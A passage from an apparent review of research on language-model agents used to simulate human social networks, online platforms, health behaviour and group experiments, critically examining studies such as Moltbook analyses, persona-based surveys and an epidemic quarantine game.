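| Clustering | The share of pairs of a person's friends who are friends with each other | Your four friends form six pairs; if three of the pairs are friends, your clustering coefficient is 0.5 |
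| Triadic closure | The tendency of two people with a common friend to become friends | You get to know your flatmate's colleague |
| Preferential attachment | The tendency of newcomers to connect with people who already have many ties | A new user starts by following celebrities |
| Homophily | The tendency of similar people to be connected | Students of the same religion are friends more often than chance would predict |

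Degree distribution and clustering describe a network's current structure, while triadic closure and preferential attachment describe how it might have grown. Researchers use "homophily" for both a pattern of ties between similar people and the preference that may have caused it. Much of the difficulty in this literature comes from using a network's structure to infer how it grew.

### Hubs that came from names

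De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, grew networks of GPT-3.5 agents by adding one agent at a time. Each newcomer read a list of the existing agents, with a random three-character name and the current number of connections for each, and picked a fixed number of them to connect with. The Barabási–Albert model, the standard model of preferential attachment, uses the same information but makes the choice with a formula:

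π(k) ∝ k^μ

π(k) is the chance of connecting to someone who already has k ties. If μ = 0, popularity makes no difference. If μ = 1, someone with 20 ties is twice as likely to gain the next one as someone with 10. If μ is above 1, a few hubs end up with almost all the ties.

The researchers varied whether newcomers could see the connection counts, and whether agents kept their names or swapped them at random before each choice.

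| | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their names | A few hubs take nearly all the ties | Broad distribution: many agents with few ties, a few with many |
| Agents swap names | Broad distribution, with older agents better connected | Narrow distribution, as in a random network |

When connection counts were hidden and agents kept their names, newcomers could not tell who was popular, so preferential attachment was impossible. The degree distribution was still broad, and it was closer to that of a real online network than when counts were visible. De Marzo and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's preference for certain letter combinations, which gave extra connections to agents whose names contained them. Swapping the names removed the effect.

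With swapped names and visible counts, the degrees roughly followed a power law, in which the number of agents with k ties is proportional to k^−α. The estimate of α was 1.93 ± 0.12, so agents with 20 ties were about a quarter as common as agents with 10. De Marzo and colleagues note that this is close to published values for Twitter. They also examined which agents gained ties as the network grew, and concluded that μ was about 1. However, the textbook model with μ = 1 gives an α of 3 in large networks. Either the agents followed a somewhat different rule or their network of about 2,000 agents was too small for the degree distribution to reach its final shape.

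### Why a matched degree distribution is weak evidence

Many growth rules produce a broad degree distribution, so a simulation that matches a real platform's distribution might still have the wrong rule. Suppose every new user picks an existing user at random and follows one of the accounts that user follows. An account with many followers appears on many people's lists, so popular accounts gain followers faster and a power law can result, even though nobody looks at popularity. The rule matters for policy because hiding follower counts would affect users who seek out popular accounts, but not users who copy one another's lists.

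The degree distribution also leaves much of the network undetermined. Six people with two friends each could form one ring or two separate triangles. Both networks have the same degree distribution, but the clustering coefficient is 0 in the ring and 1 in the triangles. A rumour that starts with one person can reach all six in the ring but only three in the triangles.

Hou and Ji (2026) show the same thing on a larger scale in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*. They mapped who replied to whom among 17,417 accounts on Moltbook, a site for AI agents, then shuffled the links at random while keeping each account's degree. The share of accounts in the largest connected group barely changed, but clustering fell sharply. Degrees therefore explained the network's overall connectedness but not its local structure. However, when they counted three-account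 patterns in a sample of 5,000 accounts, they found fewer closed triangles in the original network than in the shuffled ones, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in clustering.

### Whom agents choose as friends

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, tested growth rules more directly by examining individual choices. In separate experiments, their agents favoured candidates with many ties, candidates who shared friends with them, and candidates with the same hobby, region or favourite colour. Colour mattered about as much as hobby. Papachristou and Yuan compare this to psychology experiments in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. A simpler explanation is that the agents had only a few facts about each candidate on which to base their choice.

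They then placed agents in real networks, including Facebook friendships at three American universities, and estimated how much each consideration influenced the agents' choices. The table shows how many times more likely a Caltech student was to gain a tie if they were one standard deviation more similar to the chooser, shared more friends with the chooser, or had more ties overall. The figures are exponentials of the study's coefficients.

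| Language model | Similarity | Friends in common | Number of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

These models cannot all have reproduced the same students' preferences. The main comparison has no such figures for the students themselves, so it cannot show which model came closest. In a company's phone network, the agents favoured ties between managers and subordinates, which Papachristou and Yuan say fits employees' career ambitions. That is plausible, but checking it also requires comparing the agents' choices with the employees' own.

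More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 picked the best-connected candidate so consistently that their networks resembled stars. The study's power-law exponents are a less reliable guide to such differences. A larger exponent means fewer hubs, and Papachristou and Yuan interpret it as a sign of weaker hubs when comparing settings, but as a sign of stronger hubs when comparing models.

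Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, made a stronger comparison by checking generated networks against eight real friendship networks among groups such as students, physicians and prisoners. They wrote 50 personas that matched the US population in gender, age, race, religion and party, and generated 30 networks with each of three methods. Asking the language model for the whole network at once gave too few ties and too little clustering. Asking it to choose friends as one persona at a time came much closer to the real networks, and showing each persona the ties formed so far also produced realistic hubs.

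For this last method, the distance between simulated and real distributions averaged 0.330, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. The best classical model scored 0.499, even though the researchers had set its parameters using the real networks. Because the comparison covers several measures at once, it is good evidence that the simulated networks have a realistic structure. However, the main results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best match of six language models, so they slightly overstate how well language models do in general.

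The political ties were much less realistic. Chang and colleagues measured homophily as

H = (observed share of ties between parties) / (share expected if ties ignored party)

A value of 1 means party makes no difference. The last column shows what each value would mean in a population split evenly between two parties.

| Network | H | Ties that cross party lines |
|---|---|---|
| Personas that cannot see existing ties | 0.18 | 9% |
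| Personas that can see existing ties | 0.34 | 17% |
| Twitter | 0.53 | 26% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party ties, and their networks split into two disconnected parts. The eight friendship networks contain no information about politics, so the researchers took the Twitter figure from earlier work on users who follow politicians. Such users are probably more partisan than most, so the real exaggeration may be larger than the table shows.

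Giving the personas interests did not solve the problem, because the language model wrote political ones. It listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5% of the Democrats and 0.2% of the Republicans. The language model also seemed to underestimate homophily by race and religion, so weakening every preference for similar people would not correct its networks.

### Echo chambers on a minimal platform

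Agents on a simulated platform meet through posts instead of choosing contacts from a list. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 agents whose personas came from a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, an agent running on GPT-4o mini either shared a news story or reposted something from its feed. If it reposted, it could also follow the post's author. Each feed had ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five popular posts from accounts it did not follow.

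Three familiar patterns appeared across five runs:

- **Echo chambers.** The E–I index, which is cross-party ties minus same-party ties, divided by their sum, averaged −0.84. About 8% of ties therefore crossed party lines.
- **Unequal attention.** The top 10% of agents had 75–80% of all followers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.
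- **Amplified extremes.** More partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09).

The evidence that more partisan users attract more followers is weak. A correlation of 0.11 means partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform, in more extreme forms than a real company would be likely to adopt.

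| Change | Followers of the most popular agent | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Unfollowed accounts' posts appear newest first | 56 | Partisan agents gained a larger advantage |
| Less-reposted posts get priority | 132 | No measurable effect on echo chambers |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Posts that score well for empathy and reasoning get priority | 168 | Cross-party ties rose to 13%; partisan agents lost most of their advantage |
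| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

They conclude that these problems may lie in the basic design of social media, because the problems arose without a recommendation algorithm. But the standard feed contained a simple one that filled half of it with popular posts. Replacing it with a chronological feed cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51 and for reposts from 0.94 to 0.73. Handing out the same numbers of followers and reposts at random would give about 0.21 and 0.50, so in both cases the chronological feed removed around half of the inequality beyond what chance would produce. The conclusion holds up better for echo chambers, which the chronological feed did not reduce.

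Larooij and Törnberg compared their results with patterns reported in earlier research, not with platform data. They wanted a minimal model that reproduced these patterns, not one that matched exact values. In their simulation, 8% of ties crossed party lines, far below the roughly 26% implied by the Twitter figure above, although the two populations differ. The segregation may also come largely from the personas. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) found much more cross-party following after they removed a few partisan statements from the personas.

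### Recommendations and news feeds

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of recommendation. One adds permanent ties between users, like a "people you may know" feature, and the other shows individual posts to users outside the author's network. In the main experiments, 100 agents on artificial networks discussed remote work for 200 steps, and the researchers repeated each condition ten times. Opinions ran from −1 to 1, and their variance was the measure of polarisation.

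Without recommendations, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64, as it would if half the agents held an opinion of 0.8 and half −0.8. Both kinds of recommendations raised it by similar amounts, between 0.05 and 0.12, but they also showed each post to more agents. When the researchers compared runs with equal numbers of exposures, the increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, so part of the effect came from agents reading more.

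Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues used no data from a real platform. Their results depend on how agents react to posts. In a separate test, agents hardened their views after 27–40% of messages from the opposing side, depending on the language model. If people harden their views less often, real recommendations may polarise them less. Showing the same messages to human participants would be a fairly cheap way to measure how often they do.

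One platform simulation includes a comparison with a human experiment. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets and tried several ways to get them to engage with news. The table shows how much of the agents' activity, such as likes and reposts, involved news.

| Feed | Share of activity involving news |
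|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added, apparently from celebrities | 15.0% |
| Two news posts added near the top | 40.8% |

Adding news also worked in a 2024 field study of people by Yu and colleagues, and the effect per extra news post was similar to the simulation's. Matching the effect of an intervention is the most demanding level of match, but this comparison is loose because the human study measured news watching, while the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows.

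The comparison also leaves out the largest effect, which came from moving news to the top. Agents received all 40 posts in one prompt, so their preference for the top posts reflects how GPT-4o mini handles a long list. People favour the top of a feed partly because they stop scrolling, so there is no reason to expect the effect to be the same size in people.

### Platforms whose users are AI agents

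Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to observe AI agents on Moltbook, a site that works like Reddit but whose users are agents that people set up and leave running. Moltbook shows how AI agents behave together, but it does not test whether they can reproduce human behaviour. Nobody asked its agents to represent a human population, so a difference from Reddit does not mean that a simulation failed.

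De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed the site's first eight months, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. They excluded posts flooded by spam bots, which held about half of the comments. They compared the rest with published results for Reddit:

| Exponent | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Power law for comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 |
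| Power law for subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 |
| Growth of direct replies with size of discussion | 1.03 | About 1 |
| Growth of upvotes with size of discussion | 0.79 | About 1 |

On both Reddit and Moltbook, a few posts and communities attract most of the attention. But over the full eight months, a lognormal curve fits the number of comments per post on Moltbook better than a power law does. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. A general reluctance to upvote would not explain this difference, because it would reduce votes by the same proportion in small and large discussions. De Marzo and colleagues tested four other explanations, including downvotes and the author's popularity, and ruled them all out.

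Even closely matching patterns can have different causes. Wide discussions tend to be shallow on both sites, and the mathematical relationship between width and depth is almost the same. One known process that produces this relationship makes discussions both deeper and wider as they grow. But on Moltbook the longest chain of replies is typically about three comments, regardless of the discussion's size, so new comments make discussions wider but almost never deeper.

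In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that during Moltbook's first 40 days, 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. The human range is a rough comparison because it combines mutual following on Twitter with exchanges on Reddit. Estimates for Moltbook also vary, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 19.7% reciprocity for the first three and a half days. Still, a human-looking distribution of attention is poor evidence that simulated users socialise like people if agents that so rarely answer one another can produce it.

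It is also unclear how independently the agents act. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz that found about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts. The site also directs much of what agents do through a checklist that they normally download and follow every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared successive versions of these instructions with the agents' activity and found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Posts per day fell by half after the checklist was redesigned at the start of March.

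## Agents' individual decisions checked against surveys and epidemiological studies

Errors in individual decisions can cancel out in a group's total, much as the errors for adults and seniors did in the French hospital admissions. Suppose 100 employees have a cough, and half of them have paid sick leave. In reality, 40 of the 50 with sick leave stay at home, but only 10 of the 50 without it. In the simulation, 25 in each half stay at home. Both totals are 50, so comparing the totals would not reveal the errors. If the government then extends sick leave to everyone, and the newly covered employees behave like those who already had it, 80 people will stay at home, but the simulation will still predict 50.

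Researchers can look for such errors without comparing the simulation to a recorded epidemic. They check whether the agents show the same patterns that surveys and medical studies have established in people, such as poorer people being less likely to get tested.

### Knowing a relation and reproducing it

Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, ran such a check on people who inject drugs, a group about whom modellers have little data. They took 224 profiles from a synthetic population based on drug users in Chicago and gave a language model two versions of each, identical except that the person had had stable housing for at least a year in one and had been homeless for at least a month in the other. For each version the model returned 11 outcomes for a typical four-week period, including weekly injections, overdoses,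 the share of injections with a used syringe, enrolment in treatment and infection with hepatitis C.

The researchers compared the results with the directions of 28 associations, drawn mainly from meta-analyses and cohort studies. Seven concern housing. For example, homeless people inject in public more often than housed people. The other 21 link two outcomes, such as treatment and overdoses, which should be negatively correlated. The researchers compared only directions because the original studies differ too much in their definitions and populations to set exact target values.

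Some relations could not be computed at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put nobody in treatment, housed or homeless. DeepSeek-V3.2 also put nobody in treatment, and it gave everyone zero overdoses. A correlation needs variation in both quantities, so Claude's output has no value for the six relations between treatment and another outcome, and DeepSeek's has none for those six and four more that involve overdoses. Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind therefore report two recovery rates:

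C = Σ E(g) A(g) / Σ E(g)

U = Σ E(g) A(g) / G

E(g) is 1 if relation g can be computed and 0 if not. A(g) is 1 if the direction of g agrees with the literature and 0 if not. G is 28. C leaves missing relations out of the denominator, and U keeps them in.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable relations | 22 | 18 | 28 |
| Relations in the right direction | 18 | 13 | 19 |
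| C | 18/22 = 82% | 13/18 = 72% | 19/28 = 68% |
| U | 18/28 = 64% | 13/28 = 46% | 19/28 = 68% |
| Right directions when asked outright | 26/28 = 93% | 25/28 = 89% | 23/28 = 82% |

C ranks DeepSeek above GPT-OSS, although DeepSeek reproduced six fewer relations. DeepSeek benefits from the ten relations on which it produced nothing to score. An epidemic model that used its answers would have a population in which nobody overdoses, so the missing relations must count as failures. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its survey simulation got 84.3% of group differences in the right direction, but it counts an answer that does not change as half right. Applying that rule to DeepSeek's ten missing relations and its one housing difference of exactly zero would raise its score from 46% to 66%, almost level with GPT-OSS.

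None of the three scores is impressive compared with a simple rule. Eighteen of the 28 directions are positive, so a program that assumed every pair of quantities rises together would get 18 right, the same as Claude. If the program also assumed that treatment lowers every other quantity, it would get 24 right.

In a separate test, shown in the last row of the table, the researchers asked each model directly whether two things rise together. The models did much better at this than at generating people in whom the relation holds. The clearest case is that, in the literature, people who inject drugs more tend to smoke or snort them less. All three models answered this correctly, but among the people they generated, the correlation between injecting and smoking or snorting was +0.85 for Claude, −0.07 for DeepSeek and +0.45 for GPT-OSS. Claude seems to have treated some people as heavy users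 who do more of everything, whereas real users often replace one route with another.

Two features of the method could help explain the gap. Each prompt describes one person, while a correlation is a property of the whole population. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer. If a model put everyone's chance of being in treatment at 30%, it would answer "no" all 224 times. Asking the model for a probability and drawing at random, as some of the simulations described earlier do, might fix the treatment variable, but Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind did not try it.

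Counting how many effects go in the right direction also ignores their size. DeepSeek passed on syringe sharing with a difference of 0.08 percentage points between homeless and housed people, and when the researchers resampled the profiles, the direction was right in only 56% of samples. Claude passed on public injecting with a difference of 56 points. The meta-analysis behind that target reports an odds ratio of 4.23, which corresponds to a difference of at most about 35 points, whatever the starting rate. Claude's effect therefore looks too big, though the comparison is rough because the studies count people who inject in public, while the agents report the share of their injections that happen in public.

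Averages over the profiles can also mislead. With a reworded prompt, GPT-OSS showed no average effect of homelessness on hepatitis C infection, because 19 profiles had become infected and 19 had become uninfected. Rewording also changed the sign of the housing effect in 43% of GPT-OSS's individual comparisons, compared with 17% of Claude's and 7% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because it gave constant answers, and the effect on overdoses can't change sign when the overdose count is always zero.

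Some of the 28 targets are doubtful. One, based on the literature, is a negative relation between number of injection partners and syringe sharing. All three models got it "wrong", both when asked about it and when generating people. But the underlying studies looked at sharing with a particular partner, and someone with many partners may well share less with each and still share more in total. The study also did not simulate an epidemic, so it is unknown how much the wrong relations would change simulated infections.

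### Who reports an illness

In *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied whether people with flu symptoms choose to get tested and report them, which affects what health authorities see. The simulated people live in downtown San Francisco and Atlanta, and the program draws each one's age, gender, race, education and income from census figures for the neighbourhood.

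Like AgentTorch, the simulation avoids querying a language model for every agent. Two age groups, four racial groups, two genders, three levels of education and two of income make 96 combinations. The researchers asked four small models about each combination at least five times and stored the answers in a "decision bank". The entry "10121 | 4 | 1" means that the answers for people with the traits coded 10121 were four yeses and one no. When an agent falls ill, the program looks up the agent's code and picks one of the stored answers at random. An agent that draws a yes enters the official count only if it tests positive (a 5% chance) or, failing that, gets a diagnosis from a doctor (50%), so about half of the willing agents are counted. Agents with symptoms stay at home whatever the answer, so the shape of the epidemic curve is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions.

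About 65% of agents in each city chose to report. Income accounted for 19.7% of the variation in predicted reporting rates, education for 16.8%, the choice of language model for 4.4%, and age, race and gender together for 0.7%. Telling agents that a relative had reported an illness, or adding a public health message, changed the cities' average reporting rates by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The simulation replaces an earlier version that made the same decision with a logistic regression fitted to survey answers. The two versions' rankings of demographic groups agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.42 in Atlanta and 0.41 in San Francisco. Income hardly matters in the survey-based version, where people over 65 report most, but it is the most important factor in the new one, where age hardly matters. The new version's predicted rates also vary more, from 4% to 100% compared with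 38% to 96% before. Khaokaew and colleagues consider the wider range an improvement because a regression tends to smooth away unusual groups. It could equally reflect a stereotype of poor people as non-compliant. The study has no data on who actually reports, which would be needed to decide between these explanations.

As a substitute, the researchers used a survey on willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19:

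| | Agents who would report | Survey respondents who would get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Low to high income | 74% to 96% | 54% to 81% |
| Lowest to highest education | 68% to 97% | 54% to 76% |

The gradients run in the same direction, and other studies cited in the paper found less testing and reporting in poorer households. But the agents disagreed with the survey on age and gender, which Khaokaew and colleagues discounted by arguing that vaccination and reporting depend on age differently. That may be true, but it means that disagreement with the survey could not count against the agents, while agreement could still count in their favor.

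### Too little variation

The missing treatment and overdoses are an extreme case of a general fault, which is that simulated people differ from one another too little or in the wrong way. This changes epidemics even when the average behavior is right. Suppose the virus from Dewberry Hollow, with an R0 of 3, spreads in a town where half the people stay at home on any given day. If everyone decides by tossing a coin each morning, an infected person is out on half of the days and infects 1.5 others at the start, and the final-size equation gives 58% infected. If the same half always goes out and the rest always stay in, each case among those who go out infects three others at the start. The outbreak then grows much faster but infects only 47% of the town.

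Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, used three months of activity logs from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They gave 11 language models each user's profile and history and asked what the user did next. Real users liked, bought or otherwise engaged with less than 10% of what they saw, and the models overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. Simulated customers were also too polite when complaining to customer service. The ratio of variation in one user's behaviour over time to variation between users was about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones, so the simulated users were barely distinguishable from one another. Chen and colleagues call the result a "positive average person".

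"Average" is not quite the right word for what happens with detailed personas. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test for them. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. One of their measures is the effective number of answer options in use:

E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

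Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares choosing each of the five options. E is 5 if all options are equally popular and 1 if everyone picks the same one. People scored 3.69 on average. One role-playing model, which chose the middle option 83.7% of the time, scored 1.36.

Most of the models used a reasonable range of options, but their personas fell into a few tight clusters, while people spread out across the whole space of possible answers. The models that followed their instructions most faithfully produced the most polarised populations. In those populations, personas described as high on a trait differed from those described as low by more than six standard deviations, and psychologists call a difference of two "huge". Such agents act out a label, so those with the same label are nearly identical. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 made the populations only slightly more varied,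 and they became more clustered.

### Training for approval

Companies build a chatbot by first training a base model to continue text, then training it further to give answers that people approve of, including that they be helpful, fair and safe. This second stage could explain some of the politeness, since a model trained to give approved answers may also predict that people will behave in ways others approve of.

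Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this by comparing 120 base models with their further-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other games with several rounds. They correlated the probabilities each model gave to the possible choices with what people chose. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It still led by about five to one when both versions received identically formatted prompts, and telling the models to play a selfish person did not eliminate its lead.

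The result reversed in simpler tasks. The further-trained models won by about four to one in one-round games and by about two to one in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that further training helps where people roughly follow theory and hurts where they bluff, retaliate or react to earlier events. A months-long epidemic seems closer to the longer games, because people grow tired and resentful. But an agent without memory, as in Dewberry Hollow, faces a new one-round decision every morning, so it isn't obvious which result applies.

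The comparison covers the whole second stage, so it can't isolate the effect of the part aimed at safety. Xiao and colleagues do not show that this stage causes their clusters either, because all of their models had been through it. Further training on role-play made the clustering worse in the cases they examined. Training a model to be less agreeable also carries a risk. *HumanLLM* (2026) trains models to express human biases and antisocial traits, and warns that these models may produce manipulative or toxic content outside research.

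### Do richer personas help?

Agents given only a few demographic labels may act like stereotypes, and may need to know more about the people they represent. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to give them that information. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views, and each agent's prompt included the full transcript of one person's interview. Participants and agents then answered the same questionnaires, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

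On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the agents chose the participant's answer 68.85% of the time. Participants repeated their own answer 81.25% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 85% is the first number divided by the second:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Agents given only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interviews added about 11 percentage points of raw accuracy. A revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports scores of 83% for interview agents, 82% for agents built from survey answers, 86% for agents with both and 74% for demographic agents. In these results, a long interview is about as useful as a good questionnaire, and additional information brings smaller gains.

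The improvement is much less clear for behaviour. In five economic games played for money, the interview agents' errors were not significantly smaller than those of the simpler agents. Park and colleagues also repeated five psychology experiments. The agents found the same four effects as the participants, and the sizes of the effects correlated at 0.98. But one experiment had an enormous effect in both groups and dominates that figure, and without it the correlation is about 0.75. Most of the agents' effects were also far too large:

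| Experiment | People | Interview agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ames and Fiske | 9.45 | 12.59 |
| Halevy and Halali | 0.90 | 2.98 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| Schilke and colleagues | 0.33 | 2.97 |
| Rai and colleagues (no significant effect) | 0.04 | 0.09 |

These figures are differences between group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. If agents in the same group answer too much alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the effect looks bigger. The exaggeration may therefore come from the same lack of variation, even in agents given 6,500 words of individual detail. This is a serious error for policy, because a simulated health campaign could look several times as effective as a real one.

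A later test with newer models separates individuals from groups. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. They built 500 personas from answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. With GPT-5.4, the results for the panel's regular questionnaires were as follows:

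| Information in the prompt | Answers that match the person's own | Distance from the real distribution of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background, such as age and income | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background, summary of past answers and the most relevant past answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The distance to the real distribution fell by 42%, while individual accuracy rose by only about five points. Richer personas make the agents' answers more varied, which brings the totals closer to reality even if the wrong agents hold the minority views, as in the example of the 100 employees. Jia and colleagues also sorted the real people into types by their answers and did the same with the personas. For GPT-5.4, the two sets of types agreed no better than chance.

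Information about behaviour, or about motives close to it, appears to help more. Chen and colleagues raised one model's AUC for predicting a user's actions from 0.52 to 0.67 by giving it that user's own history. With another user's history instead, the AUC was 0.49. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, measured how much people care about others' gains relative to their own and put the resulting profiles into the prompts of eight models. In a game where two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue, the profiles brought the agents' choices up to 70% closer to people's.

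The equivalent for an epidemic would be a record of what people did the last time they were ill or under restrictions. VacSim's survey-based personas and GABLE's contact diaries partly provide this, as do the questionnaire answers given to agents in the Baghdad epidemic game. But such records are hard to use in large simulations. Chopra and colleagues could simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers only because thousands of agents shared each prompt, so the prompts could not include any individual's history.

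## Human group experiments repeated with language-model agents

A survey can show that people with paid sick leave stay at home more often when they are ill. It cannot show that the sick leave is the reason, since these people may also have more secure jobs. An experiment can, because the researchers change one condition for a randomly chosen group and keep everything else the same. The result is a difference:

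effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

Repeating a human group experiment with agents tests whether a change in conditions affects them as it affected people. Suppose a new rule raises cooperation among people from 40% to 60%. Agents that go from 70% to 90% are too cooperative, but they reproduce the 20-point increase. If the agents instead stayed at 50% under both the old and new rules, they would match the human average across the two, but a researcher relying on them would wrongly conclude that the new rule has no effect. Effects are harder to reproduce in groups than in individuals because each participant also reacts to the others.

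### The Baghdad epidemic game

The Bluetooth epidemic game that Ferencz and colleagues simulated was a randomised trial, reported in *App-based Epidemic Game to Model Belief-Behavior Mapping and Cost Incentives* (Colubri, Grozdani and colleagues, 2026). It ran on the campus of the American University of Iraq-Baghdad from 16 to 30 November 2025, according to the record of the *AUIB epigame dataset* (2025).

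The experiment randomly varied the penalty for quarantining. A day in quarantine left players in one group with 5 fewer points than staying active would have, and players in the other with 10 fewer. Points improved a player's chances in a lottery for gift cards.

Ferencz and colleagues gave each of about 456 agents four belief scores, taken from the players' survey answers on a six-point scale. Each score averages an answer about real life with one about the game. The seriousness score combines two quite different concerns, because the real-life question was about the player's health and the game question was about the chance of winning a gift card.

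The agents ran on DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 70B, Nemotron 120B and GPT-OSS 120B. With all four models, infections peaked lower over the 15 days than in a simulation where nobody quarantined. Perceived seriousness was the best predictor of quarantine, with a coefficient of 0.33 (p = 0.002). Each extra point multiplied the odds of quarantining by e^0.33, or 1.39, which would raise an agent's chance from 50% to 58%. But every prompt gave the agent its scores and told it to use them, whereas the human players got no daily reminder of their answers.

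### Similar explained variation, different behaviour

Beliefs and cost group together explained about as much of the variation in quarantining among the agents as among the human players (pseudo-R² of 0.055 for agents and 0.072 for people). These figures are poor evidence that the two groups behaved similarly, although Ferencz and colleagues call them comparable.

The share of variation explained does not show the direction of a relationship. If a belief correlates with quarantining at +0.25 in one population and −0.25 in another, it explains 6.25% of the variation in both, although worried people are more likely to quarantine in the first and less likely to in the second. Both figures also leave well over 90% of the variation unexplained. Among students, the rest might come from exams, friends or forgetting to open the app. Among agents, it might come from the number of sick contacts or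 chance in the language model's output.

The randomised cost is a better test, and the agents reacted to it only weakly. In the regression that gives the coefficient of 0.33, agents with the higher cost quarantined slightly less, but the difference was well within chance (−0.18, p = 0.45). A second regression, which lets the effect of cost vary with beliefs, gives a larger and statistically significant coefficient of −0.54, equivalent to 42% fewer days in quarantine. However, this appears to describe an agent that scores 0 on all four beliefs, and the scale starts at 1. For an agent in the middle of the scale, at 3.5, the same regression gives a reduction of about 10%:

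−0.543 + 3.5 × (−0.017 + 0.055 + 0.086 + 0.001) = −0.106, and e^−0.106 ≈ 0.90

Among the human players, the effect of cost depended on their health beliefs, but Ferencz and colleagues did not find this pattern in the agents. None of the four terms that would show it was statistically significant, though one came close (p = 0.083). The pattern matters for policy because paying people to quarantine works best if the money goes to those whom the cost would otherwise deter. Ferencz and colleagues suggest that the agents may favour the responsible choice, or may have treated avoiding infection as the aim of the game.

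The prompt may also be at fault, because it mentions only "possible large penalties" and does not mention death. With the simulation's death rates, about 30% of infections are fatal, and an agent that dies loses all its points. An agent with 100 points therefore loses 30 on average if infected, ignoring future earnings. Giving up 5 points to quarantine is worthwhile if the risk of infection that day is above 17%, and giving up 10 points is worthwhile only if the risk is above 33%. An agent could not have worked this out from the prompt.

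In another experiment, the prompt placed the agents in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom. Quarantine rates were almost identical across the four countries (p = 0.97), and between 436 and 447 agents caught the disease in each. The prompt described location only as something that affects exposure, so the agents might still respond to a description of, for example, how much people trust their government.

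Ferencz and colleagues ran each model only once. In a smaller test, they repeated identical situations ten times, and Nemotron's consistency was about 0.6, where 0.5 is an even split between two answers and 1 is perfect consistency. That corresponds to giving one answer about 72% of the time and the other 28%, so a second run could have produced quite different results.

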